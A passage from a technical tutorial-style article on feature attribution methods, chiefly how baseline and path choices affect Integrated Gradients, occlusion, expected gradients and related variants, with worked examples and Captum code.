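Next it applies the `sign` option. The default, `absolute_value`, gives evidence for and against the class the same colour. `positive` sets all negative scores to zero, and `negative` sets all positive scores to zero. Only `all` shows both in different colours, on a scale from red through white to green. The tutorial displays its Integrated Gradients map with `positive`, so a reader can't tell whether any part of the photograph counted against "cat".

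Then Captum clips outliers. It adds up the scores in order of size, smallest first, until they make up at least 98% of the total, and uses the last score added as a threshold. It divides every score by this threshold and clips anything beyond 1. The option `outlier_perc`, which is 2 by default, is a percentage of the total attribution, not of the pixels. Suppose 100 pixels in a 224 by 224 image each score 10 and the other 50,076 each score 1. The pixels that score 1 make up 98.04% of the total of 51,076, so the threshold is 1. The scores of 10 are then clipped to 1, and the whole picture has a single colour.

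Integrated Gradients often gives a few pixels extreme scores, and without clipping the rest of the map would look empty. PyTorch's tutorial also uses a colour scale that reaches full blue at 0.25, so every pixel above a quarter of the clipping threshold looks equally important. The tutorial's occlusion map uses Captum's ordinary green scale, so the two maps would look different even if their scores were identical.

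Finally, Captum computes a new threshold for every panel. If the strongest positive score in an occlusion map is 5 and the strongest negative score is −0.1, the tutorial's separate panels for positive and negative scores both contain full-strength colours. The colour bar doesn't help, because it shows the rescaled values. Captum does issue a warning if the threshold is below 0.00001, but it stretches the scores all the same. (The warning can also appear for a perfectly good map of a probability. A total of 1 spread evenly over 50,176 pixels gives each about 0.00002.)

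Plotting the scores directly avoids most of this:

```python
import matplotlib.pyplot as plt

ig_map = ig_scores.sum(dim=1)[0].detach().numpy()
limit = abs(ig_map).max()
plt.imshow(ig_map, cmap="RdBu_r", vmin=-limit, vmax=limit)
plt.colorbar()                                      # in logits
```

Red now means evidence for the class, blue means evidence against it, and white means zero. The colour bar shows the actual scores. If the map looks too pale, one can lower `limit` by hand and state the value. Using the same `limit` for several images makes their maps comparable.

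It doesn't make different methods comparable, because an Integrated Gradients score belongs to one pixel and an occlusion score to a whole window. To compare them, one can put both on the same grid. With a window and a stride of 16 pixels, the occlusion windows don't overlap, and they form a grid of 14 by 14:

```python
occ16 = Occlusion(model).attribute(
    x, baselines=baseline, target=target,
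    sliding_window_shapes=(3, 16, 16), strides=(3, 16, 16),
    perturbations_per_eval=49)
occ_grid = occ16[0, 0, ::16, ::16]

ig_grid = 256 * torch.nn.functional.avg_pool2d(
    ig_scores.sum(dim=1, keepdim=True), 16)[0, 0]
```

Each cell of `ig_grid` is the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores in one window, and the matching cell of `occ_grid` is the drop in the logit when that window is grey. Both are in logits, and they would be equal if the windows didn't interact. The tutorial's Grad-CAM layer also has a 14 by 14 grid. Grad-CAM scores are in logits too, but at this layer they don't add up to a change in the output and their scale can be quite different, so it is safer to compare only their order with the other two grids.

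## Why does the baseline change the result?

A product of two features is enough to show how much depends on the baseline. Let $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, and suppose we want to explain the output of 1 at the input $(1, 1)$. Here are the scores for three baselines:

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | 0 | ½, ½ | 1, 1 |
| $(0, 1)$ | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
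| $(-1, -1)$ | 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The derivative of $F$ with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, so the Integrated Gradients score of $x_1$ is the change in $x_1$ times the average of $x_2$ along the path. With a baseline of $(0, 0)$, $x_1$ rises by 1 and $x_2$ averages ½, so $x_1$ scores ½. With $(0, 1)$, $x_2$ stays at 1, so $x_1$ scores 1 and $x_2$ scores 0. With $(-1, -1)$, $x_1$ rises by 2 but $x_2$ averages 0, so $x_1$ scores 0.

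For a baseline of $(b_1, b_2)$ the scores are

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = \frac{(1 - b_1)(1 + b_2)}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = \frac{(1 - b_2)(1 + b_1)}{2},$$

and they sum to $1 - b_1 b_2$, which is exactly $F(x) - F(x')$. Completeness therefore holds for every baseline and can't help anyone choose between them. Fixing the total doesn't help either. Every baseline of the form $(0, b_2)$ has an output of 0, so the scores always sum to 1, but at $b_2 = 3$ they are 2 and −1.

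Some of this variation occurs simply because each baseline sets up a different comparison. But the baseline also determines which features can get a nonzero score and at which inputs the gradients are computed.

### Features that match the baseline

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* includes a photograph of a killer whale that Inception V4 classifies correctly. With a black baseline, the Integrated Gradients map can't highlight the black parts of the whale, because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero there. The whale's back is the same black in every image on the path, so the calculation doesn't measure the effect of changing it to another colour.

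The same thing happens with any other single colour. An interactive figure in the article lets readers choose a colour from a photograph as the baseline, and pixels of that colour then get no credit, even if they belong to the main object. With the default baseline of zero on normalized ImageNet images, that colour is grey. Pixels close to the baseline colour also get less credit. In a linear model with a baseline of 0, a pixel value of 0.02 gets 2% of the score that a value of 1 would get with the same weight.

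A baseline represents missing input, so if the baseline is black, a black pixel should get no credit. This is a problem when black is part of what identifies the object, as with a killer whale.

A baseline of random noise spreads the problem over the image instead of removing it. If each baseline value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an input value near the middle of the range has a 10% chance of being within 0.05 of its baseline value. Input values that happen to be this close tend to get small scores, which adds speckle to the map.

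### Values that carry a meaning

The article's other example is a health model that takes blood sugar as one of its inputs and has learned that very low levels are dangerous. With a baseline of all zeros, a patient whose blood sugar was 0 would get a score of 0 for that feature, although that level would be fatal.

A zero baseline can be worse for less extreme values, because it can give their scores the wrong sign. Suppose a model assigns blood sugar a risk of 1 at 0 mg/dL, 0.6 at 50 and 0 at 90, and adds this to the risk from other features. With the zero baseline, a patient at 50 gets a score of $0.6 - 1 = -0.4$, as if dangerously low blood sugar lowered their risk. With a baseline of 90, the score is 0.6.

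Categorical features have the same problem. Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, give the example of a feature coded 0, 1, 2 and 3, where 0 is an ordinary category and doesn't mean missing information. If the codes stood for single, married, divorced and widowed, a zero baseline would compare everyone with someone who is single. The Integrated Gradients path for a widowed person would also pass through married and divorced, and through fractions that don't correspond to any category.

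### Inputs between the baseline and the data

Training only determines what a model does near its training data. The path from the baseline to the input may cross regions with no training data, where the gradients can be almost anything. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection to the Shapley value, which uses images that take some pixels from the input and the rest from the baseline. But a photograph faded to a tenth of its contrast may be just as far from the training data.

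To see how much room this leaves, take $F = x_1 x_2$ again and suppose that all the training data lie close to $(0, 0)$ or $(1, 1)$. The following model fits them equally well:

$$G(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2 + (x_1 - x_2)\, b\!\left(\frac{x_1 + x_2}{2}\right)$$

Here $b$ is a triangular bump that rises from 0 at ¼ to 8 at ½ and returns to 0 at ¾. Near the training data $b$ is zero, so $G$ equals $F$. The two models also have the same output along the path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, because $x_1 - x_2$ is zero there. But the gradient of $G$ at $(\alpha, \alpha)$ has an extra $b(\alpha)$ for $x_1$ and an extra $-b(\alpha)$ for $x_2$. The area under the bump is 2, so the scores change from (½, ½) for $F$ to (2.5, −1.5) for $G$.

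The example is contrived and doesn't show how often trained networks behave like this. Sarpong and Commey discuss unfamiliar inputs as a weakness of perturbation methods, but the same reasoning applies to path methods. The risk probably varies with the baseline. A path from a black image consists of darkened photographs, which resemble photographs taken in poor light, whereas a path from a noise image consists of pictures under heavy static.

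### Baselines with the right output and the wrong content

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the output at the baseline is close to zero, but they explain why this isn't sufficient. A very small, deliberately designed change to a photograph of a microscope can bring the network's score for "elephant" to zero. The altered photograph then passes the check as a baseline for explaining a photograph of an elephant. But the difference $x - x'$ contains the outline of the microscope, and the heat map may show parts of it as if they belonged to the elephant.

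This can happen without a deliberate attack, because a network will usually assign "elephant" a probability of almost zero for an ordinary photograph of a microscope. In the product example, $(0, 3)$ is a baseline of this kind, with an output of exactly 0 and scores of 2 and −1.

### The constant-shift test

Changing how the pixels are stored can also change the scores, even if the network computes the same thing as before. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on MNIST, a set of white-on-black handwritten digits. The pixel values ran from 0 to 1. They then built a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so the values ran from −1 to 0.

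The second network differs from the first only in the biases of its first layer. If $m$ is the shift and $w$ a unit's weights, the new bias is $b_2 = b_1 - w^\top m$, and the unit receives

$$w^\top (x + m) + b_1 - w^\top m = w^\top x + b_1,$$

the same as before. All later activations, the outputs and the gradients are therefore identical, and both networks classify 98.3% of the digits correctly. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the explanations should be identical too, a requirement they call *input invariance*. They also tried a shift that varies from pixel to pixel, by adding a picture of a checkerboard to every image and correcting the biases to match.

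| Method and baseline | Subtracting 1 everywhere | Adding a checkerboard |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Passes | Passes |
| Gradient times input | Fails | Fails |
| Integrated Gradients, all zeros | Fails | Fails |
| Integrated Gradients, lowest pixel value in the dataset | Passes | Fails |

A baseline of all zeros is black in the first network and white in the second. Pixels that match the baseline score zero, so the black background scores zero in the first network and the pure white strokes of the digit score zero in the second. In the product example, subtracting 1 turns the input $(1, 1)$ into $(0, 0)$, which is the same as the zero baseline, so the scores drop from (½, ½) to (0, 0).

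A baseline filled with the lowest pixel value passes when the data shift by −1, because that value also moves from 0 to −1 and the baseline stays black. It fails when a checkerboard is added to the data, because the baseline has the same value at every pixel. The difference $x - x'$ then contains the checkerboard, which shows up in the heat map.

To show that somebody could exploit this, Kindermans and colleagues drew a cat. They chose the shift so that gradient times input for one particular digit would produce the drawing,

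$$m = \frac{\text{drawing}}{\text{gradient}} - x,$$

and limited it to the range from −0.3 to 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the map for gradient times input, and also in the Integrated Gradients maps with either baseline.

The scores change because of how the baseline is chosen, not because of the integral. If the baseline shifts with the input, to $x' + m$, the differences and the gradients along the path stay the same, so the scores do too, for any $m$. This is affine scale invariance again, which holds only if the baseline is converted along with the input. Rules like "all zeros" or "the lowest value anywhere" don't convert it properly. Using the lowest or average value at each pixel separately would pass the checkerboard test.

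Normalizing the data can undo the shift, but Kindermans and colleagues don't consider this a general solution because other transformations might still cause failures. One method they tested, PatternAttribution, passed with all the shifts. It derives its reference point from the covariance of the data, which a constant shift doesn't change.

### What carries over to occlusion

Occlusion replaces part of the image with baseline values, so it has most of the same problems. A black square on the killer whale's black back changes nothing, so that region scores zero. In the blood-sugar example, the risks are additive, so occlusion gives the same −0.4 and 0.6 as Integrated Gradients. Occlusion also fails the constant-shift test if the replacement value is always zero, because the square is black for one network and white for the other.

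Occlusion also evaluates the model where there were no training data, but at $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$ rather than along the path between $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. $G$ outputs −8 and 8 at these two points, so the occlusion scores are 9 and −7 instead of 1 and 1.

Occlusion does not use the output at the baseline unless a window covers the whole image, so checking that this output is near zero is pointless for occlusion. This is also why the two methods differ so much for the baseline $(-1, -1)$. The Integrated Gradients attributions sum to 0 because the output is 1 at both the input and the baseline, but occlusion replaces one feature at a time, which changes the output from 1 to −1.

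Grad-CAM passes the constant-shift test because the activations and their gradients are the same in both networks.

### How much do the scores change in practice?

Haug and colleagues compared six kinds of baseline on tabular data. They tested each with Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two versions of SHAP, on five datasets with between 11 and 561 features, covering subjects such as spam, credit-card fraud and reoffending. For each combination, they replaced the highest-scoring features with random noise and recorded the model's F1 score. A steep fall in F1 suggests that the model relied on those features.

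Two of the six baselines often had trouble beating a random one. One drew each value uniformly from the feature's range, and the other was the observation farthest from the input. The other four usually did well: a constant, a blurred copy of the input, Gaussian noise around the input, and an average over training examples. No baseline was best everywhere, and on the fraud data all six performed about equally.

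Haug and colleagues suspect that the weak baselines lie outside the data distribution. This is plausible for the farthest observation, which may be an outlier. It also fits the good results of the constant baseline if the constant was zero, because they standardized the continuous features, which makes zero the average. This explanation fits the Gaussian noise less well, because they centred the noise on the input rather than on the data as a whole. They caution that the pattern may not hold in general. Their neural networks had only one hidden layer, and they note that the uniform baseline did well in an earlier test on images. Their test also replaces the removed features with noise, so it has a baseline of its own.

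Šarčević and Frid (2026) found less sensitivity to the baseline in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*. They trained a network to detect depression from electrical activity at 19 scalp electrodes, recorded from 140 people, half of them patients. Five models, trained on different splits of the participants, averaged 91% accuracy. The researchers ran Captum's Integrated Gradients with 100 steps on 4,000 correctly classified two-second segments. The baseline was either zeros or Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of the training data.

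They ranked the electrodes by their scores and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. They describe the agreement as consistently high in all five splits, but give no values in the text. They also describe the alternative to zeros as noise in one place and as "subject-specific local baselines" in another, so it is not entirely clear what they compared.

Even if the rankings had agreed perfectly, the individual explanations might still have differed, because Šarčević and Frid averaged absolute scores over time, segments and people before ranking the electrodes. In a linear model whose inputs are Gaussian with mean zero, for example, replacing a baseline of zeros with independent noise of the same variance multiplies every electrode's average absolute score by $\sqrt{2}$. The ranking doesn't change, but a quarter of the individual scores change sign. Their result is therefore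 reassuring about which electrodes matter overall, but much less so about the explanation of one patient's recording.

In Šarčević and Frid's study, DeepSHAP disagreed most with the other methods, with a tau of 0.36 to 0.44. The tau between Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM (supplemented with gradient times input to get scores per electrode) was 0.93. DeepSHAP used 40 training segments as baselines, which might explain part of the gap. But it also computes its scores by a different rule, and these figures can't separate the two possible causes.

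### What is a baseline for?

Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline to meet two conditions. The network's output for it should be near zero, so that the reader can interpret the heat map without considering the baseline. The baseline should also convey "a complete absence of signal", so that whatever the heat map shows belongs to the input. For object recognition, a black image meets both conditions, and so does an image of noise, though black may give cleaner edges. For text, they use a zero vector. It doesn't correspond to any word, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of length zero represents complete unimportance.

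Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, reject the condition that the model's output for the baseline should be near zero. Their main example is DETR, an object detector that outputs boxes and class scores. Given an all-black image, DETR still outputs nonzero box coordinates and scores, and finding an input that produces a chosen output is extremely difficult. They think the condition seemed reasonable only because people mostly applied Integrated Gradients to classifiers with a softmax, which pushes most probabilities close to zero.

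Cui and Fan argue that one should choose the baseline by looking at the input alone and accept whatever output the model gives for it. The scores then attribute the difference between the model's outputs for the image and the baseline to the difference between those two inputs. Any baseline is then legitimate, including another photograph. To explain a single image, they still recommend all zeros, because they consider this closest to how both people and models perceive images.

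A baseline with an output of zero is not necessarily neutral, especially when the output isn't a probability. A box coordinate of zero is a position at the edge of the picture, not the absence of a box. Logits have no natural zero, since adding 5 to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Even for probabilities, zero may not be neutral. With two classes, the neutral output is 0.5, and a baseline that scores 0 for "ill" is one the model confidently classifies as healthy.

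But the output at the baseline can still give a useful warning. In the blood-sugar example, the model assigns a high risk to a level of 0, so the near-zero check would reject that baseline, whereas a preference for all zeros would allow it. The score of −0.4 is correct as a comparison, because the patient is at less risk than somebody with no blood sugar, but a doctor is unlikely to ask for that comparison.

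In the product example, the near-zero condition rules out $(-1, -1)$ but allows $(0, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 3)$. If zero means the absence of a signal, also requiring that absence leaves only $(0, 0)$. If the features are standardized, zero means "average", and the requirement does not clearly select a baseline. For Cui and Fan, all four baselines are acceptable. For instance, the scores (1, 0) from $(0, 1)$ describe the effect of raising $x_1$ when $x_2$ is already at 1.

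The comparison with $(-1, -1)$ is also correct, but its zero scores are easy to misread as meaning that neither feature matters. The outputs are equal, so there is no difference to explain. Each feature contributes −½ on the way to $(0, 0)$ and +½ afterwards, and these cancel to give a score of 0.

A black image satisfies both conditions from 2017 and is Cui and Fan's preferred baseline, but with it the killer whale's black back receives no attribution. The constant-shift test also weakens Cui and Fan's argument that zero is the natural starting point for a model. In the second MNIST network, zero represents white, even though that network computes exactly the same thing as the first.

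Cui and Fan also propose judging explanations by the completeness gap. This gap is zero for every baseline in the product example, so it can't show whether a baseline is sensible.

Sarpong and Commey take a more relaxed position, counting dependence on the baseline as a failure only if researchers don't say which baseline they used, or if they present their scores as the only correct ones. Otherwise, they think scores from different baselines ought to differ because they are answers to different questions. This works well for the product example, where the disagreement disappears once each pair of scores is reported with its baseline. But it doesn't explain why $F$ and $G$ get different scores when the stated baseline is $(0, 0)$ for both and the models fit the training data equally well. One gives (½, ½) and the other (2.5, −1.5).

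## Which baseline or path should be used?

The right baseline depends on which comparison the scores should explain. Researchers have proposed baselines ranging from a black image to one generated by a second network. Other proposals change the path between the baseline and the input. All these proposals differ in what they treat as a missing feature, which axioms they satisfy and how much computing time they need.

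### Baselines made from a single image

A constant colour is the least demanding baseline, since it needs no data and only one run of Integrated Gradients. It represents an absent feature by one fixed value, so pixels of that colour receive no attribution. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes four alternatives for images.

The *maximum distance* baseline is the valid image that differs most from the input. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it replaces every value below ½ with 1 and every value above ½ with 0. Each value then differs from its baseline by at least ½, so no colour scores zero just because it matches the baseline. But this baseline is a high-contrast negative of the photograph, so it still contains the object's outline and doesn't represent missing information. It can also lead to opposite scores for nearly identical pixels. In a linear model with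 a weight of 1 on every pixel, a value of 0.49 scores $0.49 - 1 = -0.51$, while a value of 0.51 scores 0.51.

The *blurred* baseline is a smoothed copy of the input. It represents missing information as a loss of fine detail, which matches how people think of missing information in an image. However, a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes when the image is blurred, so it gets little attribution. For example, the middle of a killer whale's black back stays black unless the blur is wide enough to mix in the surroundings. The user has to choose that width.

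A *uniform noise* baseline gives each pixel a random value from the valid range. A *Gaussian noise* baseline adds noise to the input itself, so the photograph is still visible when the standard deviation $\sigma$ is small. Averaging the scores over many random baselines removes the speckle that a single baseline leaves in the map.

### Expected gradients

Erion and colleagues' *expected gradients* does this averaging efficiently. If $D$ is the distribution of baselines, the score of feature $i$ is

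$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

In practice, one draws $k$ random baselines, picks a random point on the path from each, and averages the $k$ results. This takes $k$ gradients in total, instead of a whole path integral for each baseline.

The expected gradients scores sum to $F(x)$ minus the average output over the baselines. For $F = x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, if half the baselines are $(0, 0)$ and half are $(1, 1)$, the Integrated Gradients scores are (½, ½) for the first half and (0, 0) for the second. Expected gradients averages these to (¼, ¼). The sum is ½, which is the output of 1 minus the average baseline output of ½.

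Random sampling makes the scores from expected gradients less precise. On a linear model, Integrated Gradients is exact with a single step, but expected gradients with $k$ draws has a typical error of the feature's weight times the standard deviation of its baseline values, divided by $\sqrt{k}$. With 500 draws, the error is still about 4.5% of the weight times the standard deviation. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* also found that expected gradients needs more samples than Integrated Gradients to come close to completeness.

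Averaging over baselines can still leave the method blind to one colour. In a linear model, the average score is the weight times the difference between $x_i$ and the average baseline value. Uniform noise therefore gives the same result as a mid-grey baseline, and a value of ½ scores zero. In a deep network, the gradient varies from one baseline to another, so the differences need not cancel.

Gaussian noise has a more serious problem because the average baseline is the input itself. Every feature of a linear model therefore gets a score of zero (ignoring any clipping to the valid range). The product $x_1 x_2$ also gets (0, 0), and $x^2$ gets $-\sigma^2$ whatever $x$ is. The scores depend on how the output curves around the input, which is rarely what someone asking about contributions wants.

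This choice of baseline resembles SmoothGrad. If we write the baseline as $x' = x + \varepsilon$, expected gradients averages the first expression below, and the variant of SmoothGrad that multiplies by the input averages the second:

$$-\varepsilon_i\,\frac{\partial F\big(x + (1 - \alpha)\varepsilon\big)}{\partial x_i} \qquad \text{and} \qquad (x_i + \varepsilon_i)\,\frac{\partial F(x + \varepsilon)}{\partial x_i}$$

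The Distill article calls SmoothGrad and expected gradients quite similar. (It omits a minus sign, but this doesn't affect its maps because they plot absolute values.) SmoothGrad takes the gradient at the noisy image, whereas expected gradients takes it at a random point between that image and the input. The difference in the multiplier matters more. SmoothGrad times input multiplies the gradient by the input, while expected gradients multiplies it by the input minus the noisy image. On a linear model, SmoothGrad times input therefore gives $w_i x_i$, and expected gradients gives zero because the noise averages out.

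The article suggests, without testing the idea, that SmoothGrad's maps look smooth because independent noise breaks the link between neighbouring pixels, so the network can no longer rely on one pixel from a group.

### Training samples and GradientShap

Erion and colleagues draw the baselines from the training data. This treats a missing feature as one whose value we don't know, though we know what inputs generally look like. The baselines are real images, but the points between a baseline and the input are two images superimposed.

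The comparison also depends on what the training set contains. If 90% of the pictures show dogs, the scores for "dog" mostly reflect how the input picture differs from other dog pictures.

Captum provides this method as `GradientShap`:

```python
from captum.attr import GradientShap

gs = GradientShap(model)
runs = torch.stack([
    gs.attribute(x, baselines=train_images, target=target,
                 n_samples=25).detach()
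    for _ in range(20)])
gs_scores = runs.mean(dim=0)
gs_error = runs.std(dim=0) / 20 ** 0.5              # standard error
```

Here `train_images` is a batch of training images, normalized like the input. For each sample, Captum picks one of them at random, picks a random point on the line to the input, and multiplies the gradient there by $x - x'$. It can also add Gaussian noise to the input first, but doesn't by default. The default is only 5 samples, which makes the typical error ten times as large as with 500. The loop above takes 500 samples in batches of 25 to save memory, and uses the differences between batches to estimate the error.

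GradientShap converges to the Aumann-Shapley value. Sarpong and Commey describe it as an estimate of the expected Shapley value, which can differ, as in the earlier example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$.

### Baselines from another class

A pathologist usually wants to know what distinguishes a tumour from healthy tissue, not from an average slide. Vu, Vo and colleagues (2025) explain classifiers for microscope slides in *Contrastive Integrated Gradients*. The software cuts each slide into patches and turns each patch into a feature vector, and the classifier makes one prediction from all the vectors.

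They rejected three common baselines for this task. A vector of zeros may have an unintended meaning in the feature space. The dataset mean favours whichever class is more common. Random patches may come from the same class as the slide, in which case the difference contains little that distinguishes the classes. For slides with a tumour, they draw the baseline patches from slides without one. This requires labelled slides, and a healthy slide can also differ from the input in ways unrelated to the tumour, such as staining.

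Vu and colleagues also change the output that they explain. Instead of one logit, they attribute the squared distance between the logits at the input and at the baseline. The scores add up to this squared distance, so a positive score no longer means that a feature raises the logit. For a single logit $x_1 - x_2$, the input $(1, 3)$ and a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives 1 and −3, which sum to the change of −2. The contrastive version gives −2 and 6, which sum to 4. The second feature lowers the logit but gets a positive score because it moves the logit away from its baseline value. The method also violates linearity, since doubling the logits quadruples the scores. The opposite-class baseline also works with ordinary Integrated Gradients.

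With 1,000 classes there is no single opposite class, so *GANMEX* (2020) lets the user choose a target class and generates the realistic image of that class closest to the input as the baseline. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network makes images and another learns to tell them from real ones, and includes the classifier being explained in the training. For the cat photograph, the baseline could be a similar picture that the classifier calls a tabby. Pixels that are the same in both pictures get no credit. That is a flaw with a black baseline, but it is appropriate here because the question is why the classifier chose "tiger cat" over "tabby".

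The paper reports better heat maps and better results on several metrics than with existing baselines. But the method requires training a GAN, and the explanation depends on what the GAN changes in the image. If it changes the background along with the animal, the background may receive attribution too.

### Text and tables

For text, the baseline replaces the vector of each token (a word or part of a word) with zeros or with the vector of a special token. A *padding token* fills up short texts, but models normally ignore it, so its vector may have had little training. A *mask token* stands for a hidden word in the training of models like BERT, so it is the closest of the three to "unknown word", but most text-generating models don't have one. With any of these baselines, it makes sense to leave the start and end markers unchanged, since they are not part of what the user wants to explain.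 The straight path from the baseline to the input passes through vectors that don't correspond to any token.

For tabular data, a common baseline is the average of each column. This works for continuous features such as blood sugar but not for categories. If a column contains 1 for married people and 0 for everyone else, its average might be 0.4, a value no person can have. Training samples avoid this when used as baselines, but points along the path can still have such values. A baseline chosen with domain knowledge can be better still. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) cites a particle-physics study in which averaging over background events gave more meaningful attributions than a baseline of zeros.

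### The 2020 comparison

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* also tested its baselines on Inception V4 with 1,000 correctly classified images. For each baseline, it ranked the pixels by score, removed the highest-ranked ones, and plotted how much of the original logit remained. It removed pixels by replacing them with the mean or by blurring them. The training-sample and uniform baselines did better than most of the others. The blurred baseline also did well, especially when the test removed pixels by blurring them.

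Because neighbouring pixels are similar, a second version of the test removed a whole box around the heat map's centre of mass. All the baselines did about equally well, and only slightly better than a map of random noise. The article suggests this is because the object is usually in the middle of the picture, where a random map's centre of mass also lies.

The article gives several reasons for not naming a best baseline. Every method used 500 samples, although constant baselines need fewer than random ones. The blur width and noise level were somewhat arbitrary. The test relies on its own definition of a missing pixel, which may favour a baseline that uses the same definition, and a network's response to altered images is hard to interpret. Above all, nobody knows what the correct heat map for Inception V4 is.

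Sarpong and Commey advise that a zero baseline is almost always wrong for images and that a blurred or average image is more appropriate, and they cite this article in support. The article criticises constant baselines, but that criticism also applies to an average image, which is usually a constant grey. The article explicitly reaches no conclusion about which baseline is best.

### Paths that sharpen or steer

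Two methods from 2020 and 2021 change the path to reduce noise in the maps.

*Blur Integrated Gradients* (2020) starts from a heavily blurred copy of the input and gradually reduces the blur, so large shapes appear first and fine edges last. On a straight path from a blurred baseline, however, every edge is already present at about half its contrast by the halfway point.

The blur path doesn't depend on the model, so the method keeps linearity, implementation invariance and completeness. But the path isn't always monotone, because a pixel's value can fall and then rise as the blur is removed. For example, a white dot inside a black ring on a white background is nearly white under heavy blur, darker under moderate blur and white again in the original image. A pixel can therefore get a negative score even if raising its value never lowers the model's output.

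*Guided Integrated Gradients* chooses its path step by step, moving the features with the smallest partial derivatives first to avoid regions where the gradient is large and erratic. (Sarpong and Commey incorrectly say that it follows the largest partial derivatives.) Each step depends on the gradient at the current point, so the steps for one image can't run as a single batch.

The method violates linearity because its path depends on the model. For $x_1 x_2 + 10x_1$ from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, the derivative with respect to $x_2$ is smaller, so $x_2$ moves first and the output stays at 0. Then $x_1$ moves and is credited with all 11. If we explain the two terms separately, $x_1 x_2$ gives (½, ½) and $10x_1$ gives (10, 0). These add up to (10.5, 0.5), not (11, 0).

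### Spectral Integrated Gradients

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, also put large structures before fine detail, but they can start from any baseline. Their method has four steps:

1. For each colour channel, subtract the baseline from the input, which gives a matrix of differences.
2. Apply *singular value decomposition*, which writes the matrix as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern is one column profile times one row profile, and its singular value $\sigma_i$ measures its strength.
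3. Fade in the patterns, strongest first. Pattern $i$ starts at $s_i = (1 - \omega)(1 - \sigma_i/\sigma_1)$ and reaches full strength at $s_i + \omega$. The parameter $\omega$ is 0.4 by default, and a value of 1 gives the straight line.
4. At each step, multiply the gradient by the change in each pixel, and add up the results.

Here is the decomposition for an image of four pixels with a black baseline:

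$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.96 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.24 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.04 & -0.08 \\ -0.08 & 0.16 \end{pmatrix}$$

The singular values are 1.2 and 0.2. The first pattern fades in as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 0.4, and the second as it goes from 0.5 to 0.9. The top-right pixel therefore rises to 0.48 and falls back to 0.4, while the bottom-right pixel rises to 0.24 and then to 0.4.

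Suppose the output is the product of these two pixels, 0.16. In the first stage, each pixel gets half of $0.48 \times 0.24$, or 0.0576. In the second, the top-right pixel falls by 0.08 while the other averages 0.32, so its score drops by 0.0256. The bottom-right pixel rises by 0.16 while the other averages 0.44, so its score increases by 0.0704. The final scores are 0.032 for the top-right pixel and 0.128 for the bottom-right, whereas the straight path gives each pixel 0.08.

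So the method doesn't preserve symmetry. The two pixels have the same value and baseline, and swapping them never changes the output, yet one gets four times as much credit as the other. Kim and colleagues prove a different property that they call symmetry preservation. If flipping or rotating an image doesn't change the classifier's output, the heat map flips or rotates with the image.

The method keeps completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance, but it loses non-decreasing positivity because pixels can overshoot, as they can with the blur path. Their claim that it keeps all the axiomatic guarantees of Integrated Gradients is therefore too strong.

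### How much of the gain comes from the path?

Kim and colleagues measured quality by subtracting the result of the deletion test from that of the insertion test, so a higher score is better. They ran three paths from three baselines, using ResNet-18 and 500 ImageNet images:

| Path | Zero | Mean colour | Blurred input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (Integrated Gradients) | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
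| Guided | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

The spectral path depends least on the baseline and has the highest average. Its advantage over the straight path is 0.189 with the zero baseline but only 0.010 with the blurred one. Changing the baseline of ordinary Integrated Gradients from zero to blurred recovers most of the difference. With the mean baseline, the guided path is slightly better than the spectral one.

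The paper's main benchmarks use the zero baseline for Integrated Gradients. On ImageNet with ResNet-18, the spectral path scores 0.342, compared with 0.312 for the blur path and 0.159 for the straight path. The improvement over the straight path would probably be much smaller if both started from a blurred image.

Other checks in the paper support the choice of path. Replacing singular value decomposition with each of three other ways of ordering an image from coarse to fine lowered the average score from 0.405 to between 0.273 and 0.351, so coarse-to-fine order alone doesn't explain the gain. The method takes slightly longer than Integrated Gradients, at 1.21 seconds per image compared with 1.05.

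The setting $\omega$ needs care, since raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered the ImageNet score for ResNet-18 from 0.342 to 0.230. The method is also mainly for images. On film reviews classified by DistilBERT, a small language model, it scored 0.223 with the default setting, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.272. The strongest patterns in a matrix of token vectors don't necessarily carry the main meaning of the text.

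### FRInGe

Martino and Tschiatschek define the baseline by the model's prediction instead of by the pixels. In FRInGe, short for Fisher–Rao Integrated Gradients, information is absent when the model gives every class the same probability. The method starts at the input and looks for a path to such a prediction:

1. Take the square roots of the class probabilities. Their squares sum to 1, so they are the coordinates of a point on a sphere. Draw the shortest arc from the current prediction to the uniform one.
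2. Mark evenly spaced waypoints on the arc. The spacing depends on how much the prediction may change in one step.
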